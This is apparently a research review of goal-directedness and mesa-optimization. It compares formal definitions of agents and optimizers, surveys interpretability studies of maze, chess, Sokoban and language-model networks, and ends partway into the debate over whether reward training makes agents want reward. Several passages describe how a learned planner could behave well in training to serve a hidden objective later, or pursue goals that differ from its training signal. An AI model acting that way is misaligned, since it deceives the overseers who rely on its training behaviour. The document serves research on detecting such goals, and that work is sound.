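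The method can also distinguish what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means to something else. The mouse responds to changes in the ice, so it might care about where it stands. To test this, the experimenter gives the mouse cheese regardless of its position. If changes in the ice then no longer affect what the mouse does, position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse values something for its own sake, its policy should still respond to changes in that thing after the experimenter has stopped the thing from affecting anything else.

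Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. Many familiar systems don't meet this definition on their own. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They also count a reinforcement learning system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy that training produces.

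Language models complicate this verdict. Even with frozen weights, a model may stop using a command if its prompt states that the command now deletes files instead of copying them. The model has then adapted to the new consequences without retraining. Whether a frozen network passes therefore depends on whether its inputs include information about the change and whether it can use that information.

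### Seven cases compared

The table applies each criterion to the same cases. Some entries, mainly those for the bottle cap, the thermostat and the chess engine, come directly from the works, and the others follow from the definitions. The bacterium swims toward sugar by changing direction at random, but less often when the sugar concentration is rising.

| Case | Internal search on an explicit objective | Small target despite disturbance | Selection or control | Agent or device | Adapts to changed consequences | MEG |
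|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither | Device | No | 0, with only one possible output |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its room | Control | Borderline | Only together with its designers | High for temperature |
| Bacterium | No | Yes, weakly | Control | Borderline | Only together with evolution | Above 0 for reaching sugar |
| Frozen Q-learning agent that takes the top-scoring action | Borderline | Yes, if it learned the task well | Control, with a one-step selection inside | Agent, if the goal is simpler than the rule | Only together with its training | High for reward in familiar situations |
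| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Control, with selection inside | Agent | Yes, if it receives the new rules | High for winning |
| Policy that always pulls the left lever | No | No, if the target is payment | Neither | Device | No | 0 or 0.69, depending on the setup |
| Language model | Unknown from behavior | Possibly, when it acts with tools and corrects errors | Control, with or without selection inside | Depends on the task and the observer | Sometimes, if its prompt describes the change | Uninformative for its text, usable for outcomes |

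The left-lever policy shows how behavioral measures can go wrong. If only the left lever pays, the policy is perfect, so it scores 0.69 for payment. If only the right lever pays, the policy does as badly as possible but still scores 0.69. If the paying lever varies at random and the policy could see which one it is, the score drops to 0. The policy is the same in all three setups, but only the last shows that it ignores payment.

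The choice of outcomes matters just as much for a language model. MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a model on the text it outputs, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions. It would be more useful to score a coding agent separately on passing tests and on producing working software, in situations where it can achieve one without the other.

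### What it takes to encode a value

The claim that a network encodes a value is about its weights or its activations (the numbers it computes while running). An experimenter could support the claim by decoding the goal from the activations, showing that the network uses the goal in choosing, or editing the goal so that the agent competently pursues something else.

An experimenter can use decoding to study an agent that walks to cheese in a maze. This means recording the agent's activations and training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them which square the agent is heading for. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information. The cheese was visible in the input, so the activations could still contain its location even if no later computation used it.

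To test for causal use, the experimenter removes or changes the decoded information and checks whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the agent was probably using the information. But damage to many other parts of the network would also disrupt behavior, so a lost or confused agent is ambiguous evidence.

Editing is a more demanding test. The experimenter overwrites the cheese's location with that of an empty square, and the agent should then navigate around walls to that square from different starting points. Random damage is very unlikely to make the agent navigate competently to a place the experimenter picked. Flint calls the corresponding property of physical systems retargetability. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it carry a vase somewhere else, whereas no change that small will make a ball roll to a different part of the valley. Requiring competence rules out the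 left-lever policy, because an edit could replace one fixed habit with another but could not redirect a skill.

A thermostat passes all three tests without searching. Its target temperature can be read from its dial, that target affects when the heater switches on, and turning the dial makes the same mechanism maintain a new temperature. So a network can encode a value in this sense without being an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires search. A failed edit also doesn't prove that there is no goal, because the goal may be stored in many places. To change the shape that a tree's leaves grow into, for example, one would have to alter the genetic code in all its cells at once.

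Encoding a target is different from encoding the value that selects it. Editing the encoded location of the cheese changes where the agent goes, but its tendency to go to cheese at all may lie in the weights that compute that location. Similarly, an agent with a pointer goal encodes what the signal currently favors in its activations and the rule of following the signal in its weights. An experimenter can redirect this agent by changing the displayed signal. An internalized goal would persist after that change, so redirecting the agent would require editing the network itself.

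The definitions of an optimizer differ in how much of this evidence they require:

- Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective that the search uses. This implies causal use and, given good enough tools, decoding. Editing should also work if the network stores its objective separately from its search, but the definition does not demand it.
- Demski's selection processes need some evaluation that affects the choice. His control processes need no internal representation of a goal.
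- Flint requires none of the three, and treats retargetability as a property that optimizing systems have to different degrees.
- Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues also require none. Kenton and colleagues do intervene, but on the world and not on the network.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goals can be found inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that many different internal arrangements can implement the same goal, so there is no single pattern for a probe to detect.

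The experiment shows only that these probes failed to extract the information from the weights. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks call for different answers, the weights must contain the information in some form. The networks were also simple classifiers, not agents. Variation between networks is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, such as the one Xu and Rivera (2024) pursue in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. It matters less when studying one trained agent and checking any decoded goal by editing that goal.

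Rajcic and Søgaard have another objection that applies even to a single network. A mouse might reliably find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. An experimenter who decodes "cheese" from its brain would then be mislabeling what the mouse tracks. To discover the error, the experimenter would have to offer the mouse something yellow that isn't cheese, because further edits to the encoded location would work equally well under either label.

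### Whether search is too narrow a criterion

Demski objects that the definition of a mesa-optimizer leaves out powerful systems. For example, a guided missile may model where its target is going and steer by a formula, without comparing alternatives. Demski also considers plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated environments, relatively agentic, whereas Hubinger and colleagues say plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected. The two sides don't seem to disagree about how plants work, so this part of the dispute is about terminology.

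The stakes are higher with trained networks. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which suggests moves, plays at a high level even without tree search. Training taught it to output good moves directly, which is known as amortized optimization, and it would probably not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition. But if such a network had learned the wrong goal in a setting more consequential than Go, its competence could make it harmful whether or not it searched.

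The argument for the narrow definition is that search creates an additional risk. In a situation unlike any in its training, a network that plans could work out that behaving well for now would serve its objective later. Demski accepts that controllers without search might be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. He also denies that there is one correct distinction. It seems reasonable to keep "mesa-optimizer" for networks that search, as long as nobody concludes that a network is safe because it doesn't search.

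### Whether behavioral accounts count too much

If any behavior maximizes some utility function U, a behavioral definition risks calling everything an optimizer. *Defining optimization* lists this among the hard cases a good definition must handle, along with simple physical systems that settle into a stable state. MacDermott and colleagues address it by choosing outcomes that exclude the system's own actions. Orseau and colleagues give complicated goals less weight, so saying that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does has no advantage over simply describing its behavior.

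MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any goal the system can't affect. This answers another of Rajcic and Søgaard's counterexamples, in which a mouse wanders at random in a grid without cheese. The mouse might seem to be an optimal cheese-seeker, since no other behavior would get it more cheese, but its MEG is 0 because nothing it does affects the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether the mouse is an optimizer depends on how one models the situation. But if every action has the same payoff, π_β chooses uniformly at random for every β, so MEG is again 0.

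Simple settings are a bigger problem. As Kenton and colleagues point out, when a system makes only one choice between two actions, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of what it did. The same problem arises with the rock in the pipe, because its actual behavior fits the purpose perfectly. In both cases, changing the situation might help, but collecting more data from the same situation won't.

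### Whether the label belongs to the system or the observer

Orseau and colleagues accept that their judgment of whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. In one of their examples, a triangle headed for one balloon, turned around partway, and went to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal found the triangle overwhelmingly more likely to be an agent, while one who assumed a single fixed goal found it overwhelmingly more likely to be a device. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether behavior could separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since a system usually has many interpretations as an agent.

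Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a model fits a system, and that the model depends on choices we could make differently. For example, we could model a mouse as wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They also raise the problem of two mice watching each other, where neither can be modeled properly without a model of the other's reasoning.

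These are good reasons to state the modeling choices, but they don't make the verdicts arbitrary. Once an observer has fixed the possible goals, the outcomes and the environment, the calculation has one answer, and predictions based on it can be wrong. The observer who assumed the triangle's goal couldn't change predicted its path much less accurately than the one who allowed changes. Experiments can also answer many of the questions about cheese. If a mouse that has just eaten is offered more food and ignores it, then ending its hunger was the better description of its goal. When two descriptions of a goal agree about every situation the system could meet, they give the same predictions.

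### Predicting behavior in new situations

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations in which they measure it. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of an environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems grow more capable, because behaving well may help a system pursue a misaligned goal.

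The causal account of Kenton and colleagues seems the most useful for prediction. In a new situation, familiar actions often have different consequences, and their method is to create such situations and record what changes. The search-based account would predict as much or more if someone had already found the network's objective and its model of the world. Knowing only that a network searches doesn't help predict what it will do.

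The causal account can also distinguish reward as an end from reward as a means. Suppose an agent's score decides whether its developers deploy it, and its actions affect deployment only through the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure of goal-directedness must then be at least as high for the score as for deployment, so it can't show which of the two the agent ultimately wants. Kenton and colleagues' method would be to convince the agent that deployment no longer depends on the score, and then change which actions score well. An agent that wanted only deployment would have no reason to respond to that change.

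The formal guarantees of this method assume that agents respond optimally to every change they are told about, which trained networks do not. Shah and colleagues' agent kept following a misleading partner. It may not have valued reward, or it may never have learned what a penalty implied about its partner, and its behavior in that one test fits both explanations. Retraining the agent with partners that are sometimes wrong could help separate them, but it might change the agent's goal as well as its understanding. Decoding could show whether the network represents the penalty, and editing could show whether its choice of route depends on that representation.

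## Search and learned shortcuts inside trained networks

A network that picks good actions might compare options each time, or it might have learned in training which action suits which kind of situation. Networks using these two methods can earn the same reward in training and then behave differently in new situations. In the last few years, researchers have used decoding and editing to investigate which method particular networks use, mostly in networks that play games.

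### Direct and amortized optimization

An agent performs direct optimization when it runs the search a*(s) = argmax_a E[ U(outcome) | s, a ] afresh for each situation, for example through a tree of possible moves. Amortized optimization moves this work into training. A learning algorithm takes a set D of situations with known good actions and fits the weights φ of a function f:

φ* = argmin_φ E[ loss( f_φ(s), a* ) ], averaged over the pairs (s, a*) in D

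In a new situation, the agent evaluates the fitted function once and takes the action it outputs. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the good actions, so the algorithm has to find them by trial and error, but the result is still a function from situations to actions. Most model-free agents are therefore amortized by design, whereas agents that plan with a model optimize directly.

The word "amortized" comes from variational inference, a statistical method for estimating a hidden cause z from data x, such as an illness from a set of symptoms. The exact answer, the probability p(z | x) of each cause given the data, is often too expensive to compute. A statistician therefore takes a simpler distribution q(z; λ) and adjusts its parameters λ to minimize a quantity called the variational free energy:

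F(λ; x) = E_q[ log q(z; λ) − log p(x, z) ]

For any given x, F equals the mismatch between q and the exact answer plus a constant, so the lowest F gives the closest match. Direct optimization runs this minimization separately for each patient. Amortized optimization instead trains a network on many patients so that it outputs λ as soon as it receives x. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then be reused for every later patient.

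Suppose a heating controller has to decide how many minutes m to run the heater so that a room at temperature T ends up at 70°F. Each minute adds 2 degrees if the window is closed and 1 degree if it is open. A direct controller uses a model that includes these facts to predict the result of every whole number of minutes from 0 to 15, then picks the number that brings the room closest to 70°F. To build an amortized controller, a developer fits the line m = 35 − T/2 to three solved cases. This controller also receives the state of the window as an input, but it never learned to use that input because the window was closed in all three cases.

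| Temperature | Window | In training? | Direct controller | Amortized controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60°F | Closed | Yes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 64°F | Closed | Yes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 68°F | Closed | Yes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 62°F | Closed | No | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 60°F | Open | No | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The amortized controller handles a new temperature, but with the window open it leaves the room at 65°F. The direct controller does better only because its model includes the window. If that model also used a heating rate of 2 degrees per minute, both controllers would stop after 5 minutes. The direct controller's goal is also easier to change. Raising the target to 72°F means changing one number, while in the amortized controller you have to refit the line or work out which weights to alter.

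### Systems that combine the two

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a network to guide a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how this works in Leela Chess Zero, a similar chess engine. One output of the network, the policy, gives each move a probability, and another predicts who will win. The search visits a move more often if the policy favors it or if its predicted results are good, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. Training then moves the policy's probability for each move toward that move's share of the visits. If the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on a knight move, the policy's target for that move is 75%. The policy thus learns to approximate the search's results without searching, and a better policy makes the next search more effective.

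Best-of-n sampling adds a little direct optimization to a language model. The model writes n responses to a prompt x, a reward model r scores them, and a program returns

y* = argmax r(x, y) over the n responses

Suppose a program samples eight responses from a model and returns the one with the highest score. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time and the scorer is never wrong, the chance of returning a correct answer rises to 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%. If the scorer makes mistakes, the program will favor responses that it overrates. The search and its objective are easy to find, but they are part of the program around the model, and the model itself may not search at all.

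A reasoning model can search in the text it writes. It tries an approach, finds a contradiction and goes back, with each token becoming input to the next step. Each step might use a learned shortcut even if the text as a whole is a search. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, because the model guides a search over chains of thought and reinforcement learning then trains it on the successful ones. But AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search procedure, so they know how it compares moves. A reasoning model learns its own procedure, and the text may be an incomplete record of it.

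Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, is a useful test case because it has no separate reward or utility function. The agent perceives by minimizing the free energy F for its current observation, as in variational inference. To act, it picks the action with the lowest expected free energy:

G(a) = −E[ log p̃(o) | a ] − (expected information gain from a)

Here o is the observation that follows the action, and p̃ is a prior that assigns high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Suppose p̃ gives 0.9 to a warm reading and 0.1 to a cold one, and the agent would learn nothing from either action. Turning on the heater leads to a warm reading 80% of the time, so its G is 0.54. Waiting leads to a warm reading 30% of the time, so its G is 1.64. The agent turns on the heater because that action has the lower G.

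When there is no information to gain, active inference is direct optimization with U = log p̃(o). This objective is explicit but has the form of a prediction, so a researcher who decoded it from the agent's activations might mistake it for a belief. The objective also concerns readings, so pointing a lamp at the thermometer would satisfy it as well as warming the room would. A developer could also amortize active inference by training a network to output the chosen actions directly.

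### Redirecting a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5×5 region in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

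Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a junction. Predictions based on three distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One of these, the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. An agent that compared the lengths of the routes would have no reason to use a distance that ignores walls. So the choice between cheese and corner looks like a learned shortcut, in which nearby cheese triggers the approach.

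Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared wherever the cheese was in the maze. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

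The researchers then edited the channels by hand. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still. This suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

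This network therefore passes the tests of decoding and causal use, and partly passes the test of editing. It represents a target, but the edits do not show where the tendency to approach cheese is located. Mini and colleagues also did not find out how the network turns a target into a route, so their results are not evidence for or against search.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela with the external search switched off. The network has 109 million parameters and processes each position only once, yet it reaches a rating of over 2600 on Lichess. It had learned to match the results of a search. It might have learned only which answers the search tends to give, or it might have learned to look ahead itself.

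The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its activations for h4 might hold information about the rook's move before White has moved the knight.

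To test this, they altered each board slightly, changing Leela's preferred move but making little difference to the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board. Replacing the tenth-layer activations of the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged only 0.55.

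Jenner and colleagues also found a component that passes information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. They set to zero the one number, out of about 1.5 million, that controls this connection. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy.

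So Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in hard tactical positions. This is look-ahead, but it isn't yet search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position. Neither study showed that the policy ranks lines by an objective such as the chance of winning, which the network predicts as a separate output.

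Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) converted the activations after each layer into a move, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped there. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaced the solution, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet move.

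The later layers seem to apply a general preference for safe play. When the activations near the end of the network were changed to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The gains are too large to attribute to random disturbance, and random changes to the activations did much worse.

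The training objective, which rewards agreement with a search, would have favored the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if these positions had come up in training. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The network's prediction of the winner also favored the correct move in 97% of cases. The network probably learned caution as a shortcut because it is usually right in ordinary games, and the shortcut sometimes overrides a better answer. Someone who had found only the look-ahead in this network would have wrongly expected it to play the correct move in these positions.

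### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a model of it. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each move and keeps a memory between moves. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

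The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the plans decoded by the probes became more accurate as the extra computation went on.

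The causal test used levels in which a box could reach a target by a short route, which the agent normally takes, or a long one. The researchers altered the agent's activations to represent that no box would be pushed from the squares on the short route and that a box would be pushed from the first square of the long route, in the direction of that route. In the last layer, this made the agent solve 80.6% of the levels by the long route, compared with 4.1% for random changes of similar size. In levels where the agent itself had a long and a short way to walk, the figures were 98.8% and 27.8%. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of examples in which the agent drops a blocked route and finds another.

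Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. In its memory, 59 channels hold the plan directly. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

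The plan grows through small filters in the weights, which copy a high value from one square to the next in the direction of travel and so encode where each push takes a box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers got the agent to solve a 40×40 level by multiplying these filters by 1.4, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

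Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, a learned optimizer that acts in an environment. The evidence for search is strong, since the network extends, drops and chooses between routes. The evidence that it explicitly represents an objective is less complete. High values start at the target squares and then work much like predictions of reward, but they leave out the actual reward's penalty of 0.1 per step. The agent prefers shorter routes only because they tend to connect first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network therefore represents part of the objective as a value, but its preference for shorter routes is only a side effect of how the search runs. The edits in both studies changed the agent's routes. An edit that made it deliver boxes to an ordinary square would be better evidence that it has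 a replaceable goal.

This is also a small but clear example of a learned objective that differs from the training objective. The agent's values concern boxes and targets but include no penalty for time, even though time affected every reward in training.

### Optimization in the service of prediction

Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a pattern from examples in their input without changing their weights. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that they do this by running gradient descent internally, on a small model they build from the examples. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on transformers trained only to predict the next item in a sequence.

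In the simplest version, each sequence follows a rule of the form "multiply the last item by W", and W differs from one sequence to the next. A network can't store the right W in its weights, so it has to estimate W from the sequence. The proposal is that it keeps an estimate Φ in its activations and improves it by gradient descent on

L(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖next item − Φ · current item‖²

Each item in the sequence 1, 2, 4 is double the one before, so the next should be 8. Gradient descent can learn this rule by adjusting Φ, the number that multiplies each item to predict the next. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step gives Φ = 1, which predicts 4. A second step gives Φ = 1.5, which predicts 6, and a third gives Φ = 1.75, which predicts 7. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one simplified transformer layer, with suitable weights, can perform exactly one such step.

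Whether training produces those weights is a separate question. The construction needs each position in the sequence to hold both the previous item and the current one, and probes found that the early layers of trained transformers arrange information this way. This finding is consistent with the theory, but also with other theories. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that the trained transformer implements one step of gradient descent if the data meet a certain condition, but that in general it does something other than plain gradient descent.

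Where the network does run gradient descent, it optimizes a definite objective, and this counts as search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But the options it searches over are settings of Φ, and the objective is how well they fit the sequence so far. The network doesn't compare actions or predict the consequences of its own behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise deny that this is agentic behavior. The objective also isn't stored separately, because the attention weights implement its gradient directly.

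### Planning in language models

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to write rhyming couplets. Before the model began a second line, its activations represented candidate words to end it on, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme, so the intended last word was affecting the words that led up to it.

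The model represents a target and looks ahead to some extent. Having several candidates active at once is compatible with search, but it doesn't show that the model compares complete lines by how well they serve an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind apply only to the prompt studied, whereas their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights applies to every input.

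Shortcuts can also override better answers in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which the middle layers contained a correct answer, but later layers replaced it with one that matched false examples in the prompt or agreed with the user. If models can do this, their output alone is a poor guide to what they have computed.

### Conditions that favor learned search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces learned optimizers were "very poorly understood." Three conditions are often discussed. Varied tasks are supposed to favor search because no stored set of responses could cover them all. A preference for compact solutions is supposed to favor it because a search procedure can be much shorter than the list of answers it would produce. Search also needs enough computation per decision to consider several options. The table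 compares the networks.

| Network | What varied in training | Computation per decision | Search | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | The walls, but hardly the cheese's location | One pass through 15 layers | Not tested | Location of a target |
| Leela's policy | Positions from games of self-play | One pass through 15 layers | Look-ahead, with some evidence of several lines | Not shown in the policy |
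| Sokoban agent | Walls, boxes and targets | Three passes through three layers, and more if it waits | Yes | In part |
| Sequence-predicting transformers | The rule behind each sequence | One pass | Yes, over settings of an internal model | Prediction error, built into the weights |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Text of almost every kind | One pass per token | Candidate endings | A target word |

Variety in training seems to matter, though perhaps only for the features that vary. The transformers had to estimate a rule because every sequence had a new one. The Sokoban agent had to work out routes because the walls, boxes and targets changed between levels. The maze agent learned to get around walls, which were new in every maze, but the cheese stayed near one corner, and the corner became a goal. Similarly, quiet moves are usually safe in chess, and Leela learned a preference for them that could override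 its look-ahead. An agent might therefore plan flexibly toward a goal that it learned as a shortcut.

The evidence is mixed on whether networks compress what they learn into a compact procedure. The Sokoban agent uses the same small filters on every square, and after researchers strengthened them, the filters worked on a board sixteen times the size of those in training, which a list of responses to 10×10 levels could not do. But the agent's architecture applies the same filters everywhere by design, which made this solution easy to find. Leela runs search and shortcuts together rather than replacing the shortcuts with a single compact procedure. Sandmann and colleagues also point to work on arithmetic in which neural networks relied on a collection of heuristics, even though the task has a short exact algorithm.

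More computation per decision helps the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues examined it at regular intervals during the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could decode its plans, the more additional levels it could solve when given extra computation time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also reports plans that affect behavior in a network without recurrence, which can't run its layers again. So repeated computation isn't necessary for planning, and Leela's look-ahead is also evidence for this. But a network that runs once through a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A reasoning model gets around that limit by writing down its intermediate results and reading them back.

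These comparisons are not controlled experiments, because the networks differ in architecture, task and training method all at once. Researchers also studied several of the networks because their behavior already looked like planning, so the comparisons show that training can produce search, but not how often it does. Bush and colleagues list the effect of architecture and environment as an open question. Researchers could study it by training identical Sokoban networks on ten, a thousand and a million levels to see how many levels it takes for the plan channels to appear.

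## Whether training on reward makes an agent want reward

The Sokoban agent's values covered boxes and targets but left out the time penalty in its reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that outcomes like this are normal, and that reinforcement learning will generally not produce an agent whose main goal is its own reward signal. Many researchers had assumed it would, partly because textbooks describe the agent as maximizing reward. The essay started a long debate, and Turner has since withdrawn one of its main arguments because it does not hold for language models.

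### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, if eating pizza releases reward in a person's brain, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it.

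His argument that training won't usually produce such an agent runs roughly as follows:

1. Reward acts on an agent by changing its weights. It strengthens the computations that led to the reward, so they become more likely to run in similar situations.
2. Early in training, those computations concern the task and the agent's surroundings, not reward.
3. By the time the agent understands reward well enough to pursue it, the agent already has other goals, and it judges the pursuit of reward by those goals.
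4. So the agent will not come to value mainly its reward signal.

In one thought experiment, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's tendency to recognize trash, grab it and carry it to the can. Eventually the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself. But that would strengthen the habit of pressing buttons, and a robot with that habit would leave the trash on the floor. Turner expects a robot that values clean floors to foresee this and leave the button alone. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

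He doesn't claim that reward optimizers are impossible. He expects intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, and he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. He points out that pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal. If the two are close, though, his example suggests that agents trained by reward sometimes choose as a reward optimizer would.

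Turner also denies that a reward function is a statement of what is good. Developers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, not because they value the steps themselves. He therefore advises developers to ask what goals a given pattern of rewards would build into the agent, instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize.

### Why the order of learning matters

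A policy with two weights is enough to show what the early-training premise does. Suppose an agent can pick up a piece of trash or walk past it, and picks it up with probability

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_T · x_T + w_R · x_R))

Here x_T is 1 if the agent represents that the action will put trash away, and x_R is 1 if it represents that the action will bring reward. The weights w_T and w_R determine how much each consideration affects the choice. When the agent picks up the trash and receives a reward of 1, a policy-gradient update with a step size of 1 adds (1 − π) · x to each weight. We then offer the agent a choice between putting trash away for no reward and getting the reward without putting trash away.

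| When the agent can represent reward | w_T after one update | w_R after one update | Chance of choosing reward over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 0.5 | 0 | 38% |
| From the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only once it already picks up trash 99% of the time (w_T = 4.6) | 4.61 | 0.01 | 1% |

An agent that learns about reward late already does the right thing almost every time, so each update to w_R is about a fiftieth as large as it would have been at the start. The middle row shows the case that Turner's premise rules out.

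Real networks also build new representations during training, so x_R need not stay at 0. In the first version of his essay, Turner argued that an agent could not become a reward optimizer if it had no thoughts about reward before receiving it, because there would be nothing to reinforce. He now says that training can create new computations, but he expects it to extend existing ones more easily. When asked why an early agent wouldn't happen to think "putting trash away leads to reward", he replied that an agent in a blue room could equally happen to think "putting trash away leads to seeing a blue wall", and nobody expects that thought to dominate its decisions.

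### Gwern's objection about what a training method can produce

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The writer Gwern replied that the claim is still wrong under this restriction, because a training algorithm that doesn't plan can produce a network that does. Evolution, for example, doesn't plan, but it produced people who plan how to win at Go. Similarly, a model-free method can train a network that takes its past rewards as input and, with its weights frozen, switches to whichever option is currently rewarded. In Gwern's view, this network has learned an algorithm that optimizes reward.

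This shows that a policy may pursue reward even if the method that trained it is model-free. The Sokoban networks are further evidence that model-free training can produce a planner. But Gwern's example can't show that the network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the network's only task is to collect reward. To find out, an experimenter would have to give it another task, then make it choose between that task and the reward. An agent might use past rewards as information about which action is correct and still prefer the task to the reward when the two conflict.

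### Whether capable planners would pursue predicted reward

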